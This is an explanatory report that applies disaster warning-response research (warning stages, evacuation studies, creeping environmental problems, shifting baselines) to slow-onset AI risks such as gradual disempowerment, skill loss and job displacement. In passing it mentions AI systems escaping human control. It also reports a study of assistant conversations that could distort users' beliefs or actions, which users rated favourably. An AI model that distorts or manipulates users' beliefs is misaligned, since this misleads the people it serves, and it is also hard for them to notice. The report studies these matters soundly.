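# What warning-response research predicts about public action on slow-onset AI risks

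## Warnings, slow-onset hazards and the AI risks in question

Warning-response research is the branch of social science that studies what people do after being warned of an approaching danger, such as a flood, a storm or a chemical release. Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to explain why some warnings lead people to act and others fail, even when the danger is just as real. They have worked almost entirely on hazards that strike within minutes or days. Several of the harms that people now fear from artificial intelligence would develop over years, through small changes in how people work, learn and run their institutions. How the public would respond to warnings about these slower harms is an open question, and the older research is a reasonable place to start.

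### How the research began, and what it rests on

Stehrenberger, in *The Politics of Producing Social Science Disaster Knowledge*, traces social science research on disasters to two American groups, one formed in 1949 at the National Opinion Research Center and the other a Committee on Disaster Studies that began work at the National Research Council in 1952. The US military funded much of this research to learn how American civilians would behave under a Soviet nuclear attack. The researchers therefore studied sudden, brief, local disasters that they thought would resemble one, such as earthquakes and blizzards. Teams travelled to the scene quickly and interviewed the people there. Stehrenberger argues that this approach continued after the military funding ended and kept slow disasters out of the field. The researchers recognised that some epidemics were slow disasters, but rapid fieldwork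 could hardly capture them.

Mileti and Sorensen (1990) reviewed more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*. The warning systems they examined cover tornadoes, tsunamis, dam failures, nuclear power plant accidents and terrorist attacks, all of which they class as quick-onset threats. They included only dangers to whole communities, leaving out fire alarms in buildings and warning labels on products. The literature had grown by 2006, when Mileti, Bandy and colleagues (2006) listed nearly 350 studies in *Bibliography for Public Risk Communication*, according to COMET's *Social Context*, a lesson for people who issue warnings.

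Much of the evidence comes from interviews and questionnaires with people who have just been through an emergency. The 2006 bibliography includes, for example, a telephone survey on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor. Other researchers ask people in a danger zone what they would do if a warning came. For example, they ask coastal residents whether they expect to leave ahead of a hurricane. Others run experiments in which volunteers read different versions of a message and report how they would react. Each method has a weakness, because survivors misremember, people often don't do what they said they would, and volunteers who read an invented alert are in no danger. Interviews after a real disaster probably deserve the most weight because they concern things that people did.

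People who receive warnings rarely panic, contrary to common belief. Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, which describes how people respond to signs and messages of danger, add that inappropriate responses come more often from inadequate information than from faulty thinking. If that is true of AI as well, the public's response will depend a good deal on what the warnings contain.

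### Cues and the speed of onset

People can also learn of a danger without any warning. A warning here means a message in which a person or institution tells people that a hazard threatens them. An environmental cue is a sight, sound or smell that signals the hazard directly, such as a funnel cloud. A social cue is other people's behaviour that an onlooker takes as a sign of danger, such as neighbours packing their cars. Lindell and Perry point out that environmental cues vary a lot in quality. The roar of a tornado is unmistakable, but people easily misread the sea drawing back from the shore before a tsunami. Ionising radiation and some toxic chemicals give no environmental cue, so people depend on warnings and on one another.

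Hazards also differ in speed. A rapid-onset hazard, such as a flash flood, goes from first sign to harm in minutes to days. The harm from a slow-onset hazard, such as a drought, builds up in small steps over months to decades. Some writers call these creeping hazards. The United Nations disaster-reduction office (UNDRR) makes much the same distinction in its *Definition* of a disaster, which classes sea-level rise and epidemic disease as slow-onset.

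Some disaster researchers dislike the distinction between slow-onset and sudden-onset disasters because every disaster grows out of poverty, bad building and other weaknesses that took years to form. They have a point about how disasters arise, but the interval between the first sign and the harm still matters to anyone who has to issue or act on a warning. A longer interval gives people more time to act, but according to UNDRR's *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters*, they often ignore slow hazards until these have become emergencies, sometimes when the damage can no longer be reversed.

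### AI risks that build up slowly

A slow-onset AI risk is harm from AI that accumulates through many small changes. The most ambitious account describes gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces them step by step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that large institutions serve human interests partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mostly because the institutions cannot run without people. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders. Beliefs and songs survive only if people pass them on. Once AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions depend less on people and lose much of the pressure to look after them, even if no AI system rebels.

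Wages have made up around 60% of US national output for over a century, and household spending makes up around 70%, so money flows to people for their work and back to firms through their purchases. Competition pushes firms towards AI, because a firm that lets AI make decisions quickly can undercut one whose staff check every step, and the slower firm must follow or shrink. Employers and students also have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon have, which hastens the replacement they expect. In culture, AI attracts people because it can offer endlessly patient companions and stories tailored cheaply to each reader. As more conversation runs through such systems, avoiding them becomes lonelier. States could come to live on taxes from AI profits and rely on automated policing. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less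 on their citizens and have less need to listen to them.

Each step can look like an improvement, and may be one for a while, as output grows, public services work better and crime falls. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early phase of automation and collapse before automation is complete. A worker who judged by her own pay would conclude for years that things were going well. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose their say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Taxing AI to pay everyone an income could replace lost wages, but it would make citizens dependent on the state at a time when the state no longer relies on them.

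*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligent system that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, a series of smaller disruptions wears down society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, after AI-driven manipulation, insecure household devices, surveillance and mass unemployment have been making one another worse for years. She compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor, and to the proverbial frog in slowly heating water. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual drift that requires no collapse, whereas Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a rapid one, so a warning would have to be effective during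 the long build-up.

Two narrower risks feed into both accounts and would matter even if neither came true. One is loss of skill, where people who keep handing a task to AI stop being able to do it, or to tell whether the AI has done it properly. The other is displacement from work, where employers need fewer people, or hire fewer beginners, because AI does the work those people used to do. Not every lost skill is a harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. It counts the loss of a skill as disempowering only when the skill was part of how a person sees the world accurately, judges by her own values or acts on them.

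### What is happening and what is still a forecast

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, is the most widely backed survey of AI risks. Some of the risks it covers are sudden: cyberattacks, biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. These fall outside this report's question, because a warning about an attack under way is much more like an ordinary warning than a warning about a slow-onset risk is. The two groups of risks aren't entirely separate, since an attack could be one of the small disruptions in an accumulative catastrophe, or the event that finally triggers it.

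Effects on work and thinking are the slow risks most likely to be observable already. By early 2026, total employment showed no sign of falling, but demand for early-career workers was declining in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing, according to passages of the safety report in The Safety Mag's *Frontier AI emerges as a new workplace hazard*. Researchers disagree about how far this will go. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* mentions early findings that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking.

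To study influence on individuals, Sharma and colleagues ran an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe form, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why. Users rated the flagged conversations more favourably than average. Some later regretted sending messages that the AI had written for them, but the experience seems to have been pleasant at the time, which makes the hazard harder for people to notice.

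This is still far from gradual disempowerment. The study mostly measured potential harm in individual conversations, and it cannot show that a society is losing control of its institutions. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the study isn't independent support either. Society-wide disempowerment and accumulative collapse both remain forecasts.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both forecasts include only the feedback that makes matters worse. Societies in these scenarios, he argues, slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas new technologies in the past met with conflict, organised resistance and changes of course. He thinks that fear of advanced AI could upend society before the AI itself does. The objection is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and organise.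 They answer that firms would use their growing wealth to sway politics and public opinion, and that automated policing would make protest less effective. Neither side has measurements to settle the disagreement, which is largely about whether people who are warned that they are losing influence will act while acting still works.

Anyone who issues such a warning also faces what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Evidence about AI risks arrives slowly while the systems improve quickly, so acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for more evidence may mean acting after the damage is done.

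### Three kinds of public action

A protective action is anything that people do, alone or together, to reduce harm from a hazard. With AI it helps to separate protecting oneself, changing one's own use of AI, and political action. An office worker protects herself by saving money against the loss of her job or by retraining. She changes her own use of AI if she goes back to drafting her own reports so as not to lose the knack. She acts politically when she votes on the issue, signs a petition, strikes or joins a boycott. (A boycott also changes her use of AI, but its purpose is to move a company or a government, so it belongs with politics.)

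These actions protect against different harms. A family that leaves a flood plain in time is safe whatever the neighbours do, but individuals have no comparable way to escape gradual disempowerment. A worker who retrains may keep her income, but her retraining does not make firms and governments depend more on people in general. Drafting her own reports mainly protects her skill. Only political action affects the larger process, and its methods may become less effective. Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes to lose their force once AI can do the strikers' jobs.

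Warning research is strongest on self-protection and weakest on political action. Stehrenberger criticises the early field for studying individual behaviour at the expense of political action, but she also describes an unusual case from Massachusetts, where polio struck several hundred children in the summer of 1955 and some communities postponed the start of school. That September, a team interviewed 326 mothers of school-age children. Few fully understood what the health officials had recommended. Of the parents who regarded the opening of schools as a real threat, only a small proportion managed to get official policy changed. This is one old study of one outbreak, but the situation is closer to the AI case than an evacuation is, because safety depended on somebody else's decision.

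### From floods to AI

Applying this research to slow-onset AI risks is an extrapolation, because no published study seems to have tested the main models of warning response on a gradual AI risk. The nearest work uses a related theory, protection motivation, which holds that people protect themselves when they think a threat is serious and likely and believe they can do something about it. *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (2026) applies the theory to students' intention to check what AI has written, and *Understanding the Relationship Between Firms' AI Technology Innovation and Consumer Complaints* (2026) applies it to customers' complaints. Neither paper deals with a harm that builds up over years.

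The hazards studied in warning research differ considerably from gradual disempowerment. Those in Mileti and Sorensen's review are unlikely events that can threaten a whole population. People can detect their possible impact, and responding before impact saves lives. Gradual disempowerment has no moment of impact, and it is hard to detect because, as Kulveit and colleagues concede, there is often no external measure of how well an institution serves human interests. Lindell and Perry intend their model for long-term threats as well as imminent ones, but the long-term threats are mostly hazards like earthquakes, which are over in minutes even though people may have decades to prepare. It is uncertain whether the model can be extended even from storms to disease. *The influence of environmental cues on behavioral response* tests it on COVID-19 and starts from doubts about how well it suits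 public health hazards.

So some of these findings are more likely than others to apply to AI. A pattern seen in floods, chemical releases and volcanic eruptions alike has a fair chance of holding for AI, because it probably owes something to how people handle alarming news in general. A figure for how many people evacuated, or how long they waited first, is specific to that event. Predictions about AI from this work are hypotheses, and they are useful only if they could turn out wrong. For example, if people who hear a warning about AI and their jobs act just as readily whether or not they have discussed it with anyone, then a finding repeated many times in disaster research would have failed to carry over to AI.

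## How people respond to a warning, stage by stage

Disaster researchers have repeatedly found that people talk a warning over before they act on it. Mileti and Sorensen conclude that most people's first response, and perhaps their second and third, is to seek confirmation by checking the message against other sources, ringing a relative or waiting to hear it again. Many officials either fear that the public will panic or assume that people will promptly do the sensible thing, but Mileti and Sorensen reject both ideas.

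Fear of panic has itself done damage. As Hurricane Carla approached Texas, the state government decided against a general evacuation warning, partly because it feared panic, and left the decision to local governments. Mileti and Sorensen accept that people may panic in isolated and unusual circumstances, but they see little in past emergencies to justify expecting it. Someone running from a flash flood may look panicked but is responding sensibly. The usual problem is getting people to move at all. This evidence comes from fast hazards, but a slow one gives people even less reason to panic, so anyone who warns the public about AI should probably worry more about indifference.

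### Mileti and Sorensen's sequence

Mileti and Sorensen describe the response to a warning as a sequence. A person hears the warning, understands it, believes it, personalises it (comes to think the hazard will affect her or her family), decides what to do and does it. People can stop at any stage.

People may never hear the warning, because the television is on but nobody is listening, or because the house is out of range of the siren. Understanding, in this model, means attaching some meaning to the message, whether or not it is the one the sender intended. One person who hears a flood warning pictures a wall of water and another pictures a few inches of runoff. Some people treat a 50% chance as certain and others treat it as unlikely. Believing means accepting that the warning is real and its contents accurate. A person can believe all of it and still think it concerns somebody else, which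 is why personalisation is a separate stage. People then generally do what seems best to them, even if an outside expert would call it irrational. Even after firmly deciding to act, they may not do so, for example because the family won't leave without a missing pet.

Mileti and Sorensen describe confirmation last but treat it as part of every stage, because each new piece of information tends to send a person through the stages again. A call to her brother, for example, may change what she takes the warning to mean or convince her that it applies to her street. Her eventual response results from a series of decisions.

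Senders influence this process through the message, its channel, its source and how often they repeat it. Radio and television usually reach the most people, though newspapers become more important when a warning runs for days or weeks. Once people have heard a warning, much the same features help at every later stage. People respond best when they learn where and when the hazard will strike, what it will do and how to protect themselves, and when they hear this often, from several sources, without contradictions. If the chance of impact is low, the sender needs to explain why people should act anyway. No single source is credible to everyone, so Mileti and Sorensen suggest a mixed panel that might include scientists, officials, the Red Cross and a familiar local personality.

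Responses also depend on the person receiving the warning. Mileti and Sorensen found many personal factors in the literature, from age and education to stress and length of residence, and reduced them to four general ones. The first is how well people can make sense of information about risk, which depends partly on what they already know and what they can see around them. The second is their social ties. Someone with many friends nearby is more likely to hear the news informally, has people to discuss it with and may have somewhere to go. Third, some people, such as parents, have an incentive to err on the side of caution. Fourth, some face constraints, such as having no car or belonging to a group that has learned to distrust the authorities.

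Mileti and Sorensen think a good enough warning can partly make up for these differences. That would be useful because the warning is the part officials control, but it remains a hypothesis. They built their model from the findings of many separate studies, and in 1990 they knew of no research project that had measured all the model's parts together.

### The Protective Action Decision Model

Lindell and Perry's Protective Action Decision Model (PADM) describes much of the same process, but it divides the decision into finer steps and covers what people think of the possible actions in more detail. In this model, environmental cues, social cues and warnings can each start the process. Exposure to the information, attention to it and comprehension must come before the decision. These three steps are largely automatic, and each can fail separately. Before a tornado struck Saragosa, Texas, an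 English-language radio station broadcast warnings, but residents who routinely listened to Spanish-language stations missed them. A person near a nuclear plant may listen closely to a radiation dose given in millirems and still not understand it.

Once people understand the literal meaning of a warning, how they interpret it depends on what Lindell and Perry call core perceptions, which are their perceptions of the threat, of protective actions and of stakeholders. Their perception of the threat depends mainly on the harm they expect for themselves, such as injury, damage to the house, or disruption to work and school. It also depends on how often they are reminded of the hazard in ordinary life, through conversation or the news. They judge a protective action by how well it would work and how much money, time, skill and help from others it would require.

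Stakeholders are everyone with a part in dealing with the hazard, including governments, scientists, the news media, employers and other households. People form views about which stakeholders are knowledgeable, which are honest, and which are responsible for providing protection. Believing that protection is someone else's job can discourage action. Lindell and Perry cite early research that attributed low rates of earthquake preparation to the belief that the federal government was most responsible for coping with earthquakes. People could easily form a similar belief that governments or AI companies will deal with the risks of AI, and that belief would be partly reasonable.

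With these perceptions in mind, a person works through five questions, given here in slightly simplified wording.

| Stage | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is there a real threat that I need to pay attention to? | Belief in the threat |
| Risk assessment | Do I need to protect myself? | Motivation to act |
| Protective action search | What could I do? | A set of possible actions |
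| Protective action assessment | Which of these is best? | A plan, vague or detailed |
| Protective action implementation | Do I need to do it now? | Action or delay |

People who can't answer one of these questions with a clear yes or no, and who think there is time, start looking for information. They have to decide what they need to know, where and how to find it, and whether they need it now. Their search turns up new cues and messages, which they have to notice and interpret like the first ones. This is the model's feedback loop, which Lindell and Perry call extremely common in sudden disasters. It usually helps people, but they can keep searching until it is too late to do anything else.

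A person who has answered every question may still not act as she intended. She may have no safe place to go or no safe route, or her husband may have taken the only car to work. Lindell and Perry call these obstacles "situational impediments" and call circumstances that help "facilitators". When people's behaviour differs from their intentions, impediments are more often the reason than facilitators.

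Lindell and Perry allow that some people skip steps. A source that is highly credible or can compel people might get immediate compliance without explaining anything. The more questions other sources leave unanswered, the more time people spend finding answers instead of preparing to act.

### One household and one flood

Suppose Ana lives with her husband and two children near a river. After heavy rain upstream, the river starts rising at 4:00 in the afternoon, and it will cover the only road out at 8:00. Forecasters spot the rise at 4:20, and at 4:40 officials send a warning to "low-lying areas along the river". Ana's phone buzzes, but it buzzes all day and she is helping with homework, so she doesn't read the message until 5:15, after her sister rings to ask whether she has seen it.

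She knows the words but isn't sure what they refer to, since she has never thought of her street as low-lying. It isn't raining, either. She turns on the local news and sees water running over a bridge she knows, ten miles upstream, so she believes the flood is real. She still isn't sure it will reach her, because the last one stopped at the end of the street. At 5:50 she notices the couple opposite loading their car. She goes over to ask why and learns that the river is expected to rise much higher this time. Now she thinks her own house is in danger.

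She could carry what she can upstairs and stay, or go to her sister's house on the hill. Her sister has room and the road is still dry, so by 6:10 Ana has a plan, with a destination, a route and a means of transport. Her husband has the car at his office, so she packs while she waits for him. He gets home at 6:40, they spend a while looking for the cat, and the family leaves at 7:00.

Small changes would have changed Ana's response a lot. If the neighbours had been away, she might have spent another half hour thinking about the last flood. If officials had named her street and given the height of the water, she would have had much less to find out. If a police officer had knocked at 5:15 and told her to go, she might have left without settling most of these questions.

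### How losses add up

Even if only a modest share of people drop out at each stage, those who eventually act can be a minority. In the example below, officials warn 1,000 households on a flood plain to leave. The shares are invented, and each is a share of the households that passed the previous stage.

| Stage | Share that passes | Households left |
|---|---|---|
| Hear the warning | 90% | 900 |
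| Understand it | 90% | 810 |
| Believe it | 80% | 648 |
| Personalise it | 70% | 454 |
| Decide to leave | 80% | 363 |
| Manage to leave in time | 85% | 308 |

At least seven in ten of the households that reach each stage pass it, yet fewer than a third of all the households leave. In this simple version, the number who leave is 1,000 multiplied by all six shares, so the same percentage-point increase helps most at the weakest stage. If 80% personalised the warning instead of 70%, about 353 households would leave. If 100% heard it instead of 90%, about 343 would.

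Few people may therefore act on a warning even if most believe it. If few people act on a warning about AI, researchers would have to ask about each of these stages to find out where people stopped.

Multiplying the shares from each stage gives an exact result only if each share describes the people who reached that stage, and researchers rarely have such figures. If one survey finds that half of a town believed a warning, and another finds that half thought themselves at risk, the share who thought both could be a quarter if the two were unrelated, or half if they were the same people. In practice the stages are connected. According to Mileti and Sorensen, people are more likely to believe a warning that they clearly understand, and more likely to personalise it accurately if they understand and believe it. Improving one stage can also change who reaches the next. A louder siren reaches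 people who weren't following the news, and they may be harder to convince than those who were.

People also don't always go through the stages in order. Mileti and Sorensen mention a teenager who evacuates because it is a chance to miss school and party with friends in another town, and an older woman who leaves only because her daughter insists. Both can leave without believing the warning or thinking it applies to them. Harry Truman, a resident who became well known during the eruption of Mount St. Helens, received the warnings and believed that the volcano would erupt, but refused to leave. The feedback loop further complicates any calculation, because someone who dismisses a warning may accept it an hour later.

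### Acting before time runs out

A household that passes every stage can still be too late. For a warning to work, the following has to hold:

detection + notification + milling + preparation < time available

Detection here runs from the first detectable sign of the hazard to the decision to warn, and notification runs from that decision until the household hears the warning. Milling is the time people spend talking, searching and checking before they take protective action. The time available is the time from the first sign to the harm, minus the time the action itself takes, such as the drive out. For Ana's family, detection took 40 minutes, notification 35, milling 55 and preparation 50, for a total of 180. The road flooded 240 minutes after the first sign and the drive took 20, so they had 220 minutes available and got out with 40 to spare. If officials had hesitated for another hour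 and the other stages had taken the same time, the family would have set out just as water covered the road.

Emergency planners make much the same division. In a summary of US Army research for people who estimate deaths from dam failures, Needham, Sorensen and colleagues separate the delay in issuing a warning, the time the warning takes to spread and the time people take to start protecting themselves. People never act instantly. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of research on public response, attributes the delay to milling, reuniting with family and gathering what they need. Parents are reluctant to leave without their children, and many pet owners without their pets.

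Officials can use up the time people need to respond before the public hears anything. As Hurricane Alicia approached Texas in 1983, the local weather office warned that the storm might turn north and hit Galveston, while the National Hurricane Center focused on a landfall further south. City officials played down the danger. Mileti and Sorensen report that by the time the storm turned, it was too late to evacuate.

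The sum is only approximate because its parts can overlap. One member of a household may be on the phone while another packs. People also adjust their pace to the time they think they have, and according to the National Academies, they act faster as impact gets closer. Research on tornadoes puts the best lead time at between 15 minutes and a little over half an hour, and people with much longer than that are less likely to follow the guidance promptly. An extra hour of warning may therefore add much less than an hour of useful preparation time. People can also misjudge the time remaining. Many of those warned of a hurricane wait until the last minute to leave, and Lindell and Perry point out that they don't allow for delays from bad weather and heavy traffic.

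Researchers are better at predicting whether a household will leave than when. Lindell and Perry knew of no research on how long people take to prepare mentally, and preparation times differed noticeably between the eruption of Mount St. Helens and Hurricane Lili. Any numbers used in the inequality will therefore probably apply to only one kind of event.

### What predicts who leaves a hurricane

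Hurricanes provide the best statistical evidence, because they threaten large populations and give several days' notice. *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) is a meta-analysis of research since 1991, which means it puts the results of separate studies on a common scale and combines them. It covers 38 studies of how people responded to real hurricane warnings and 11 in which people said how they would respond to hypothetical ones.

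People were consistently more likely to leave if they had received an official warning, lived in a mobile home or lived in an area at risk. The same was true if they had seen the storm conditions, had seen what other people were doing, or expected severe harm to themselves and their households. These factors are close to what the PADM predicts: a warning, an environmental cue, a social cue and a perception of threat. Age, income and other demographic characteristics had weaker effects, perhaps because they act only through some of the other factors. Lindell is one of the PADM's two authors, so this evidence for the model isn't wholly independent. Correlations with evacuation also can't establish that people consider these factors in the order the model gives.

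*Evacuation from Natural Disasters* (Thompson, Garfin and Silver, 2017), a review of 83 papers on hurricanes, floods, tsunamis, wildfires and volcanoes, also found that people were consistently more likely to leave if they thought they were at risk, or if the evacuation order was mandatory rather than voluntary. Habit also seems to matter. In one study of residents who faced Hurricane Ivan in 2004 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005, those who had left for Ivan were nearly six times as likely to leave for Katrina as those who had stayed.

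The two reviews seem to disagree about demographic factors. Thompson and colleagues conclude that women, younger people, white people and households with children are more likely to evacuate. But they looked at whether each study found a relationship, while Huang and colleagues measured how strong it was, and a weak relationship can turn up quite often. Several other factors show no consistent pattern. Richer people were more likely to leave in some studies and less likely in others, and in some studies income made no difference. Results for previous experience of disasters were equally mixed. *Factors Associated with Hurricane Evacuation* (2021), a later meta-analysis of 36 studies, still describes the factors behind people's decisions as inconsistent. These findings give little reason to expect that age or income alone will predict how people respond to AI warnings.

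### How far to trust the evidence

Most of these studies rely on people's memories. Among the studies of real disasters that Thompson and colleagues reviewed, some teams questioned people within about a week and one did so seven years later. A person who tried to leave and couldn't may remember her original intentions differently from one who got away. Many people who received a questionnaire also never answered it. Of the 83 papers, 52 reported a response rate below half or didn't report one. One team went back to some of the people who hadn't replied and found that they differed in important ways from those who had.

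The timing of the studies makes cause and effect hard to separate. If people who evacuated say afterwards that they had felt in great danger, that feeling may have made them leave, or leaving may have made them see the danger as greater. Only four of the studies questioned the same people more than once, and only two of those began before the disaster. Lindell and Perry acknowledge a related gap in tests of the PADM. In their model, living close to a hazard leads to experience of it, experience leads to a sense of risk, and the sense of risk leads to action. Most researchers have measured only whether each factor correlates with action. The few who tested the sequence found only partial support for it. The evidence that people check, judge and then act is much stronger than the evidence for the model's causal links.

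The evidence is also heavily American. Of the studies that Thompson and colleagues reviewed, 71 came from the United States and its territories and 12 from everywhere else. Their most striking example of a successful evacuation is from India, the subject of only two of the papers they reviewed. A cyclone killed 10,000 people in the state of Odisha in 1999. The government evacuated more than a million people before a cyclone of nearly the same strength struck the same area in 2013, and 14 people died.

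In 30 of the papers, researchers asked people what they would do, not what they had done. Huang and colleagues found that 10 of the 17 factors they could compare had effects of similar size in hypothetical and real hurricanes, and they suggest that researchers could use laboratory and internet experiments to study how people think about warnings. But this is little evidence of whether a particular person will do what she says. Thompson and colleagues found only one study that had checked this directly, with 51 people before and after Hurricane Lili, and about two-thirds of them did what they had said they would. In other studies, Black respondents were more likely than others to say they would evacuate but less likely to leave when a real hurricane came.

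Silver, who co-wrote the review, has since used a stronger design. Her team surveyed over 1,600 Florida residents in the last 60 hours before Hurricane Irma arrived, and again four to six weeks later. In the first analyses, people's sense of risk was the best predictor of who left, although some disagreed with the emergency agencies about which areas were in most danger. Researchers studying AI warnings could use the same method. Surveys and online experiments can quickly measure whether people intend to retrain, cut back on AI or support a new law after a warning, but only a second round of questions, months later, would show how many had done so.

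## How slow onset changes the response

Ana's family had 240 minutes from the first sign of the flood until the road was lost, and a river gauge could have confirmed both times. People facing a slow hazard usually have neither a starting time nor a deadline. The table compares fast and slow hazards, though individual hazards vary.

| Feature | Rapid-onset hazard | Slow-onset hazard |
|---|---|---|
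| Start | A moment that witnesses or instruments can fix | A rough date, often clear only in hindsight |
| Deadline | The time of impact | None, or one that people recognise after missing it |
| Visibility | Usually obvious once it arrives | Each day looks like the day before |
| Who notices first | Forecasters or people nearby | Local people for some hazards, scientists for others |
| Reversibility | Sudden damage, then a chance to recover | Easier to reverse early, perhaps impossible later |
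| Who can act | Each household can get out of the way | Mainly governments and firms, which may not suffer the harm |

When a hazard has no start or deadline, people cannot work out how much time they have to respond. This affects the last question in the PADM, which is whether a person needs to act now. In a flood, the answer becomes yes within hours. With a slow hazard, a sensible person can keep answering no because waiting one more day makes little difference, and so end up acting too late.

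### The Aral Sea and Glantz's thresholds

In the early 1960s, Soviet leaders began to divert more water from the two rivers that feed the Aral Sea to grow more cotton. By the 1990s the sea had dropped by about 15 metres and lost half its area. On average, the level fell by little more than a millimetre a day. The water and air also gradually became more polluted, and people's health slowly deteriorated.

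Glantz, in *Creeping environmental problems in the Aral Sea basin*, puts the sea in the same class as acid rain, deforestation and famine. A creeping problem is hardly worse today than it was yesterday, and it will be hardly worse again tomorrow, so neither officials nor the public see a reason to change what they do. Glantz describes five thresholds that a society crosses on the way to dealing with such a problem:

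1. People become aware of a change, but don't consider it a problem.
2. Some people decide that it is a problem, and others disagree.
3. People come to see it as a crisis.
4. They accept that somebody needs to act.
5. Somebody acts, which can mean anything from slowing the damage to restoring what was lost.

At the first threshold, people may welcome the change. Clearing a small part of a mangrove forest for a shrimp pond leaves the forest alive and gives the owner shrimp to sell, but many ponds together destroy the forest. At the second threshold, anyone who prefers to wait can usually find scientific support, because estimates of slow changes vary so much. Glantz mentions estimates of how fast the desert was spreading in the West African Sahel that differed by a factor of ten, and some researchers doubted that it was spreading at all.

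The early stages can take decades. The shrinking of the Aral Sea was visible from space by the mid-1970s, but the rest of the world got no confirmation until Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness in the mid-1980s. By then, Soviet farms had been taking the extra water for more than twenty years. Glantz's thresholds are a way to organise case histories, but nobody can use them to predict when a society will act. He concedes that they are partly subjective, that they differ between regions, and that people may recognise them only after crossing them.

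Glantz also explains why the people with the most power to stop a creeping problem may have little reason to. He uses the term "risk makers" for decision makers who create risks for others and not necessarily for themselves. The officials in Moscow who approved the diversions suffered nothing when the Aral Sea fell. An employer who stops training beginners because AI can do their work is in a similar position. The firm saves money at once but bears only a small part of the cost if the profession runs short of experienced people fifteen years later.

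Some people try to speed up the response by naming a point at which disaster begins. In the climate debate, a doubling of carbon dioxide became that point, although Glantz points out that nothing in particular happens at a doubling. He warns that the tactic can backfire if the facts don't support the alarm. People who warn about AI face the same temptation, since a date for catastrophe is much easier to communicate than a trend.

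### Unnoticed or neglected

Political scientists have a related idea, the creeping crisis. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines it as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that evolves over time and space. Smaller events foreshadow it, attention to it varies, and the authorities don't do enough about it. It has no clear beginning or end, and it can persist after the worst seems to be over.

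The definition usefully separates the growth of a threat from the growth of attention to it, since either can change without the other. Americans had been dying of AIDS for years, but according to Boin and colleagues, the Reagan administration began to treat the epidemic as a full-blown crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. In the Netherlands, experts warned about organised crime for years, but politicians did not make it a priority until the murder of a lawyer in Amsterdam in 2019. Attention can also fall while the threat grows, for example when the authorities deal successfully with a symptom. A scheme that found jobs for one year's graduates might reduce concern about AI and work in this way.

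Mastroianni, Capano and colleagues, in *Unpacking Creeping and Transboundary Crises*, object that almost every crisis counts as creeping under this definition, which includes both threats that arrive unnoticed and threats that everybody knows about. They would also separate crises that worsen steadily from those that come in waves.

The difference between unnoticed and neglected threats matters when planning a warning. If people haven't noticed a threat, they may need to hear about it. If they know about it and do nothing, they have stopped at a later stage in Mileti and Sorensen's sequence, perhaps because they don't expect the threat to affect them or can't think of anything to do.

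The threat to jobs seems to belong with the neglected threats. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of French people thought that AI put jobs at risk. Repeating that warning would probably achieve little. Fewer people have presumably heard of gradual disempowerment, so a simple announcement should change beliefs about it more than beliefs about jobs. An experiment could test this by giving each person one of the two messages and measuring their beliefs before and after. If both messages had the same effect, the distinction would be less useful for AI than it appears.

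### How the sense of normal moves

People can also miss a slow change because their idea of what is normal changes with it. Researchers call this a shifting baseline, and a simple model shows how much it could hide. Suppose that some condition gets worse by *r* units a year, and that people regard as normal whatever they were used to *T* years ago. Once more than *T* years have passed, after *t* years:

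real change = *r* × *t*

change in what seems normal = *r* × (*t* − *T*)

felt change = *r* × *t* − *r* × (*t* − *T*) = *r* × *T*

The felt change therefore stops growing while the real change continues. With *r* = 1 and *T* = 5, the figures are:

| Years since the start | Real change | Change in what seems normal | Felt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
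| 30 | 30 | 25 | 5 |

People feel the whole change for the first five years, but only a sixth of it after 30 years. Real memories don't follow such an exact rule. If people draw on a mixture of past years with an average lag of *T*, the felt change rises more gradually but still levels off at *r* × *T*.

The final formula doesn't include the total damage. This may be why, as Glantz observed, the speed of a change often matters to the public and policy makers at least as much as its size.

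### Tests with weather and frozen lakes

The best evidence on the length of *T* comes from a study of how often people remark on the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) examined 2.18 billion US Twitter posts from March 2014 to November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts about the weather and compared the temperature with that of the same week in the 1980s. They then checked whether people still remarked on an unusual temperature after several years of it in their county.

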